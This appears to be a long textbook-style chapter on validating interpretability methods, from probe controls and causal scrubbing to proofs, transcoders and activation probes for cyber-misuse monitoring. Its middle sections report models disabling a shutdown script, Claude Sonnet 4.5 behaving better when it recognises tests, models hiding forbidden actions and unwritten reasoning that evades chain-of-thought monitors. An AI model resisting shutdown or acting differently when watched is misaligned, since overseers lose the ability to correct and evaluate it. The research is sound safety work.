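In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in how the activation changed with the cue. Erasing the cue's direction moved the model's prediction by only 0.28% of the amount that changing the cue itself would have. This effect was still larger than that of erasing a random direction with typical geometry in all three runs, so the study would have reported a success if that had been its only control. But the direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed.

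Another method copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output by 0.194 on the study's scale when the copied activations came from a prompt with the same cue, and by 0.189 when the cue was different. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting any activations from another run.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on an edit that replaced the cue's component with that of a different cue. But the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which may explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts and did not change the rules. Results from the same model also show why the final set was necessary. Erasing the direction had a clear effect of +0.0018 on the questions used to choose the settings, but its effect on the final set was −0.0006,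 which was indistinguishable from zero.

Fixing rules in advance stops researchers from trying variations until one works, but it doesn't make an experiment sensitive enough to find a real effect. Eftekharizadeh's main method edited one direction at one token in an early layer, while the expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, where the model could still read it when writing its explanation. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether explanations use the cue, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence doesn't establish that they do. The comparison between two cues also changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

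### One false claim, several tests

These tests catch different mistakes, as the toy deception probe from the discussion of linear probes shows. That probe learned from examples in which every deceptive answer involved role-play, so it mostly detects role-play. It would probably pass a comparison with random labels, and also one with random networks, because training teaches a model to represent role-play.

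A compiled network could show that the difference-in-means method recovers a planted variable when nothing else varies with it, but that condition fails here. The probe would look excellent on a model trained to deceive only during role-play, but its failure would show on a model trained to deceive in ordinary conversation.

A prediction fixed in advance would most directly expose a probe that detects role-play instead of deception. If the probe detects deception, a deceptive answer without role-play should score above the cut-off, but it doesn't. Researchers can only make that prediction if they already suspect role-play. Comparing a method's results on trained and random networks doesn't require them to suspect a particular flaw, so it is worth doing routinely even though it rules out much less.

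## Can the faithfulness of an explanation be proved?

Researchers can prove some claims about how well an explanation matches a network, but so far only for very small networks or for small changes to a single input. None of these proofs shows that people have named a network's features correctly.

The guarantees differ in strength. An average over sampled inputs is the weakest, because it can miss rare failures. A bound that holds for every small change to one input rules out failures near that input but not elsewhere. A bound over all possible inputs is the strongest, but researchers have obtained useful ones only on toy tasks.

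### Swapping whatever a hypothesis treats as equivalent

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out a general way to test an explanation on sampled inputs. Suppose a network takes three numbers and should output "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the results, and C doesn't matter.

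If the researcher is right, some activations are interchangeable. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. We can replace C's activation with one from any input at all. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random. It then measures how much of the network's performance survives:

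$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss and "shuffled" means that the network is scored against randomly reordered labels.

The team tested a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They had already worked out which attention heads count the brackets and which one checks the nesting. Performance fell to 88% when they tested an account of how the network counts, to 84% for an account of how it checks nesting, and to 72% for both together. The last test could combine pieces of up to 51 different inputs in one run.

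They also tested induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, a simple version of this account recovered only 35% of performance. The score rose to 86% after they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by more routes.

A high score doesn't establish the hypothesis. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single step scores 100%, because no swap changes anything, but it explains nothing. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish features that always occur together in the data, like deception and role-play in the earlier probe example, because a hypothesis about either one permits the same swaps.

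Random swaps can even improve the network's performance. Suppose two components always add the same unwanted noise to an output, either +1 or −1 each, so the total error is always +2 or −2. If the swaps draw the two noise terms from different inputs, the terms cancel half the time. A hypothesis that overlooks the link between the components then scores better than it should. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this would lower its score most.

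Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. In a comment, the team also said it was confused about how to interpret the percentages. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

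### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts of a network at random, whereas *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) assumes the worst about them. The paper proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy, using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The transformers attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1.

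A brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Instead of checking (5, 20, 61, 12), it checks sequences such as (5, 5, 61, 12) and (20, 20, 61, 12). Attention takes a weighted average, so in these networks a mixture of 5 and 20 can't cause a mistake if neither number does so alone.

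Still shorter proofs group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Grouped numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring the fact that some components barely vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The last two rows take about the same amount of work, so the difference between them comes from knowing more about the network.

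These bounds are true even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation can only lower the accuracy that researchers manage to prove. The network with a proven bound of 70.2% is actually right 99.9% of the time. The gap comes from possible errors that the proof couldn't rule out without more computation, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the explanation is false. Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how tight a bound it gives for a proof of a given length. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on standards for interpretability, treats this as a general way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

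The main obstacle is small, unexplained errors. The networks' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler one. When the team simplified the matrices separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the maximum possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. The errors don't build up like this, but the team had no short explanation of why.

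The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a recipe for turning a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs many layers from one set of features, into a proof. The bound on the error after layer $\ell$ is

$$\varepsilon_\ell \leq K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 3.1 after five layers and 102.3 after ten.

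The recipe would save researchers from writing each proof by hand. But even for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the errors were too large to give a useful bound on the whole model. The bounds were informative only within a single MLP layer. Part of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. A training penalty reduced this interaction, raising the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

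Other extensions still use small mathematical tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) shows that the MLP neurons in a modular addition network approximate an integral. This explains how the MLP works and makes a short proof possible.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task on which two earlier studies had disagreed about the algorithm networks learn. Using a new explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by brute force. They couldn't get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, but a weak bound for one of the other networks could mean either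 that the explanation fails for that network or that the proof is too loose.

### Replacing part of the network

Nobody has a useful proof that an explanation of a whole language model is faithful. Many researchers instead substitute a simpler network for the parts of the model that are hardest to interpret, then study the resulting model.

A transcoder imitates one MLP block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

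$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

Here $a_k$ holds the feature strengths at layer $k$, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ converts them into a contribution to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The researchers trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To get closer to the original, they built a separate version for each prompt. They added fixed error terms for whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and froze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors.

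The replacement model with error terms matches the original's output exactly, but only because the error terms add back whatever the features miss. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features contribute 6 and 3, so the error term is 1. If we switch off whatever activates the feature that contributed 6, the replacement predicts 3 + 1 = 4, but the real MLP might output 7, a mismatch we can detect only by intervening.

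An attribution graph shows the replacement model's calculation for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contributing a letter. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models.

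Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a researcher can't trace back past them. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

A graph computed with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model attends to particular tokens. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

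Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by ablating every feature in them. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation in the original model. Their intervention method almost guarantees that direct connections will pass such tests, so the results are informative mainly about effects that run through an intermediate feature.

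They also perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph therefore seems reasonably reliable for effects a few layers away and much less so for long chains.

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps. If A causes B and B causes C, a feature that detects A can write both B and C directly. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph contains no link from B to C. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this.

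### How far features change when the wording changes

These tests cover only a sample of inputs and interventions. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead looked for the worst case around a given sentence, testing SAEs and transcoders on models from five families.

For each sentence, they chose an ambiguous word and rewrote the text before it. For minor changes, they replaced one word with a synonym. For major changes, they had a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the activation at the chosen word in each version, drew a box around these activations, and searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those for the original sentence.

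Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 distinct ones, so their overlap is 0.33. The table shows averages over layers.

| Model and method | Minor changes | Major changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
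| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff conclude that even minor changes in wording flip the dominant features. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. If two wordings give the activations (0,0) and (1,1), the box also contains (0,1), which the model may never produce.

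Their main example has the same weakness. They took a request about how "someone" could culture a sample in a laboratory and allowed that word to be replaced with synonyms such as "somebody". A search of the resulting box found a point where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. They don't show that the reworded request itself has this effect.

The features may also change because the model's output does. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful explanation should reflect such changes.

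### What the certificates cover

The same paper also proves an upper limit on the mismatch between a replacement and the original. It uses reachability analysis, which calculates the outputs that a whole set of inputs could produce, instead of running the network on each input separately.

Suppose an MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, its transcoder computes $0.5x$, and $x$ ranges from −1 to 1. Bounding the two separately gives 0 to 1 for the MLP and −0.5 to 0.5 for the transcoder, which allows a difference as large as 1.5. A better method accounts for both depending on the same $x$. On this range, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $0.5x$ plus something between 0 and 0.5, so the difference is never more than 0.5. A search that tries $x = 1$ finds a difference of exactly 0.5, so the limit can't be any lower.

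Each certificate covers one layer and one word in one sentence. It guarantees that for every activation in the box, no coordinate of the SAE's or transcoder's output is wrong by more than $\delta$. For real networks, the proved limit is usually higher than the largest mismatch found by searching, and the true worst case lies between them.

The main results are for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff also certified SAEs on the other models, the largest of which is Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters. On GPT-2, they proved that the mismatch stays below 1 for the SAE at layer 1, but the limits they proved for later layers were much higher. The mismatches found by searching also grew in later layers, so loose proofs don't explain the whole increase.

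They then retrained an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 with an extra penalty on the range of possible mismatches. This cut the typical limit by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The guarantee is still weak, though. In one set of tests, the median limit after training was about 50, while the boxes typically extended only 0.69 in each direction. The limit applies to the worst of 768 coordinates, so most may be far more accurate, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

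No certificate covers a whole model. That would require every activation reachable from one layer's box to fall inside the next layer's box, and the layer 6 boxes are about five times too small. The boxes are also built from activations recorded on rewordings of a sentence, so a new rewording could produce activations outside them.

Other researchers certify parts of the original network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when its input changes slightly.

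Their method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention, even though the ranges taken separately would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

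Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in GPT-2 that an earlier study had assigned the same role, detecting repeated names. At the smallest change tested, they could certify one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. Part of this difference was already visible without certification, because the weaker head had shown the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60 unchanged prompts, although Zhang and colleagues present the difference as one that ordinary inspection misses.

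The certified changes are also very small. By the researchers' calibration, changes two to four times as large are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. Their results for later layers are weaker because they estimate part of the error by sampling and add a safety margin instead of proving a limit on it.

### A proof does not check the labels

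Even a perfect replacement could have misleading labels. If an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, $\delta$ would be 0 whether people called a feature "deception" or "role-play", because the labels aren't part of the calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues made a mistake of this kind with arithmetic. They thought, from example texts, that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but if the wrong one were true, the feature would also be active on 17 + 28. They found such errors by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They expect the problem to be worse for features related to refusal, where nobody can list every case.

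A label can be proved correct only if someone can define it precisely, as with "the largest of four numbers". Researchers still have to test a label such as "deception" on new examples. A proof about the replacement also can't reveal a missing feature. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement with too few features might never represent the unsafe behaviour an auditor is looking for.

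## How do research teams decide which method to use?

Many teams now start with the simplest method that could answer their question and turn to a more complex one only if it fails. This is a good default, because simple methods have often matched or beaten complex ones and are easier to check. But this approach requires a test of whether a method has worked, and researchers disagree about how much such tests should guide work aimed at understanding a network.

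### Proxy tasks and method minimalism

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Its new aim was to help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, but nobody can study systems that don't exist yet. The team therefore recommends choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. One example is finding an objective that other researchers have planted in a model. A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince you that you had moved closer to the goal.

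The team learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction scores without knowing how much error was acceptable for any particular purpose. It says it learned far more from trying to use SAEs for practical tasks.

Once a team has a proxy task, it should try the simplest and quickest methods first, which the DeepMind researchers call method minimalism. Their list includes prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It also includes prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They suggest spending a few days on these methods before trying anything more elaborate. Even when a complex method works, it adds settings to tune and places where bugs can go unnoticed.

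The policy sets the order in which the team tries methods but doesn't rule any out. The team would welcome a complex method, including one that came from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important task. A method's simplicity also depends on what a team already has, so an attribution graph may be a routine first step for a laboratory with trained transcoders.

### A model that seemed to resist shutdown

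The DeepMind team used this approach to investigate an alarming result. A model solving maths problems in a command-line environment learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Some models did this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

Applying methods that use activations to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused because it had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it couldn't follow both.

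The researchers tested this by changing the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else. A model that wanted to keep running should still sometimes resist, while a confused model should comply. Gemini complied every time. This answered the researchers' question, so they stopped without examining the model's activations.

The result is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in Gemini. It doesn't establish what Gemini would do in other settings and may not extend to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team suspects that models trained heavily on code may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but couldn't check because those models are closed.

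### Steering a model that recognises tests

Reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt are less useful when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Writing more realistic tests was difficult, partly because the model could recognise text written by a language model.

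Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that a single pair of prompts was enough. SAEs did no better than this vector, although the DeepMind researchers say they would once have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept.

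The 8% may not be the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because subtracting the vector might itself cause some of the bad behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures suspicion of a test and the second measures caution. If prompts about tests also make the model more cautious, the vector might be (2, 1). Subtracting it from an activation of (2, 3) gives (0, 2), which removes the suspicion but also some of the caution. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. The team also asks whether the vector represents awareness of tests or awareness of fictional scenarios more generally.

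Researchers can check for general damage to the model by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length, and by building the test vector from several different pairs of prompts. If only the test vectors raise the misbehaviour rate, and all by similar amounts, general damage becomes a less likely explanation. But if caution always accompanies talk of a test, the test vectors could also capture that caution, and neither check would reveal it. The best confirmation would therefore be similar misbehaviour on tests that the unsteered model doesn't recognise. Even without that confirmation, the experiment showed that Anthropic could not take the original 0% at face value.

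### Exploring first and testing later

Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour rather than a proxy task. According to the DeepMind researchers, who asked him to compare the two approaches, the team then tries whatever seems promising, including features, probes, steering and prefilling, until it works out what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

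The DeepMind team also allows exploratory projects but puts more limits on them. It recommends starting with a capable model and a behaviour likely to matter for safety. GPT-2 and other small models are less suitable, because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones. The team then advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for an objective task that shows they have found something real. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once.

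The DeepMind team thinks these limits matter less for Lindsey's group because it has unusually good judgement about what to study and often works on new behaviours that few others have examined. This is plausible, but most researchers believe they have good judgement, so it does little to help other teams decide how much freedom to allow themselves. With a deadline, they at least have to look for evidence.

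### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic had also moved away from the goal of fully understanding networks. Its interpretability team had long focused on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Most of the team's work is now meant to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

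One reason to choose methods that read activations is that developers may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that models have begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its context led to the decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

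These reasons complicate method minimalism. The shutdown investigation worked because Gemini wrote down the conflict that explained its behaviour. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down might leave a chain of thought that looks complete but omits the cause. Reading the chain of thought would still be the easiest first step, but finding nothing suspicious would be weaker evidence than it was in 2025. For such models, a team may have good reason to train a probe before anything in the text looks suspicious.

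### When a proxy task leads the wrong way

A method optimised for a proxy task can do well on that task but badly at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only lies that come with an explicit admission, such as "I should lie now". Suppose 95% of the lies in a benchmark come with an admission, but only 5% of strategic lies do. The detector would catch 95% of the benchmark lies and 5% of the strategic ones.

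The team recommends trying to break one's own proxy, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing the task when it no longer tracks the goal. Noticing when that has happened is hard. A partial safeguard would be to keep a second task that nobody uses during development. If scores rise on the main task but stay flat on the second, the method is probably fitting quirks of the main task.

Critics also object that a method can score better without improving understanding. Teams that continue only the projects that beat simple baselines may drop one that discovers something true about a network but has no immediate use, and keep one that improves a monitor without explaining anything. Natural language autoencoders could fail both to beat baselines and to explain the network, since their explanations can include information that the activation doesn't contain.

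The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks a certain feature causes a model to refuse requests can predict what will happen when that feature is removed. This is a good answer once researchers have a hypothesis precise enough to make predictions, but it helps less while they are still forming one. The team also accepts that the Sonnet 4.5 work used the model's internals mainly to control the model rather than to understand it.

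### The case for ambitious work

Some researchers think practical goals steer people away from the most important discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be useful for before developing them. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work and that reducing risk doesn't require a complete theory of intelligence.

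The DeepMind team concedes that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues only that more researchers should move towards practical work, because many already prefer to follow their curiosity. The examples of Newton and Darwin give a reason to keep some people working without a proxy task, but they don't settle how much open-ended research the field needs, because they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere.

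Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field's larger ambitions. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them. He also rejects the claim that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method that attributes a network's decisions to parts of an image. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer.

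Potts is much less positive about using interpretability for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

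He wrote in August 2025, shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 result, which looks like an early case of the failure he predicted. The result supports his view that developers will need to look inside models, but it doesn't show that they will need the deep theory he also wants, because subtracting two activations was enough to expose the problem.

Interest in full reverse-engineering continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire on single neurons. Commercial interest isn't evidence that Cammarata's theory is right. But if agents can describe neurons cheaply and accurately, a complete account of a model would cost less, and researchers would need to reconsider the judgement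 that it is out of reach.

### Asking, probing, or both

Monitoring is a good test of method minimalism because researchers can compare both the accuracy and the cost of very different methods. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared four ways to detect harassment, violence, wrong factual answers and positive film reviews, using a version of GPT-4o:

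- **Zero-shot question:** they asked the model whether the text had the property and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". This needs no labelled examples.
- **Plain probe:** they trained a linear probe on the activation at the text's last token.
- **Prompted probe:** they added the question after the text, then trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question.
- **SAE probe:** they took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text and trained a linear probe on about 1,000 of the features.

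The zero-shot question was a strong baseline, but all three probes could beat it with enough training data. The probes were much better at detecting wrong answers. The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With more data, the SAE probe did about as well as the prompted probe, and it usually beat the plain probe. Combining the methods added little.

A plain probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Adding a question requires more processing, and the question's position matters when a monitor checks for several things. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and there are ten questions of 20 tokens each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation again for every question, for a total of 10,200 tokens. If the questions come last, it can process the conversation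 once and then each question separately, for a total of 1,200. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the questions last worked almost as well as putting them first.

Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when a team has enough compute for the extra processing, and SAE probes when it doesn't but can still train an SAE. The second recommendation is less convincing because the SAE probe could use information from every token, while the plain probe used only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that a similar advantage mostly disappeared when the baseline could also combine tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that simple ways of combining raw activations didn't help, but they didn't test a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The SAE probe also transferred worse than the plain one in two of their four tests on unfamiliar data.

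The zero-shot score could probably be higher too, because the researchers put little effort into the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering. They mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A team with many labels and a fixed task should therefore include fine-tuning among its baselines.

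### Probes for deployed models

A monitor for a deployed model has to handle very long inputs, avoid interrupting ordinary users, and withstand deliberate attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

Averaging is one reason a probe can miss an attack in a long text. Suppose a probe gives each of 10 consecutive harmful tokens a score of 9 and each harmless token −0.5, and flags a text if the average is above zero. With 90 harmless tokens the average is 0.45, so the probe flags the text. With 990 harmless tokens the average is about −0.41, so it does not. Averaging over each run of 10 tokens and keeping the highest average gives 9 in both cases.

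The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works roughly this way, but it also has a small nonlinear network and learns which tokens in each run to give more weight. The overall error in the table counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
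| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe's failure on long prompts justified the more complex design. An attention probe trained on long prompts reached an overall error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as many resources. Not every added complication helped. One probe that took the highest score for each of its 20 components caught every attack in long prompts, but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

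The selected probe performs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash is still much better at spotting attacks disguised as stories, so the researchers used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. This work informed the probes that Google has deployed with Gemini.

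In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory, so each token's score can reflect earlier parts of a session. They divided sessions into passages, such as a single request or action, and trained the probe on over a million labelled passages.

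The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, which read the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, added to the four running Beam, reduced output by 0.6% with 64 users. Running it on one of the original four reduced output by 4.8%.

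The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe could have learned the particular judgements of the language model that labelled both the training and test passages. That model used several calls for each passage, while Kimi K3 had one call and no training on the task. On separate, single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when the monitors had to keep false alarms low. The probe's memory seems to help mainly with locating harm within a long session. A simpler nonlinear probe without memory did about as well at deciding whether a whole session contained harm, and the two probes performed similarly when trained on only 10,000 passages.

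False alarms matter even at low rates, because harmful sessions are rare. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If 100 of every 100,000 sessions were harmful and the probe caught all of them, it would also flag about 560 harmless ones, so only 15% of its alerts would be real. A language model could review the roughly 660 flagged sessions with little compute, which is another reason to combine it with the probe.

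Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the probe reduced the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. These attacks weren't adapted to the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The team didn't test a model that was itself trying to evade monitoring. Tillman and Mossing point out that a question about the text could signal such a model to cooperate with the system it is supposed to monitor. A plain probe doesn't involve a question, so it can't give that signal.

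### Matching the method to the question

The best first method depends on what a team wants to know and what it can check.

| Question | First method to try | Check it needs | Result that justifies a more complex method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model behave this way? | Read its reasoning, then change the prompt | Make unrelated edits of similar size | The behaviour persists after every plausible edit, or the reasoning omits the cause |
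| Does a text have a known property, with few labels available? | Ask a language model | Measure misses and false alarms on realistic data | The answers are too inaccurate, slow or expensive |
| Does it have that property, with many labels available? | Train a linear probe | Test on new sources, long inputs and misleading cues | The probe fails on inputs that matter, and a richer one succeeds on them |
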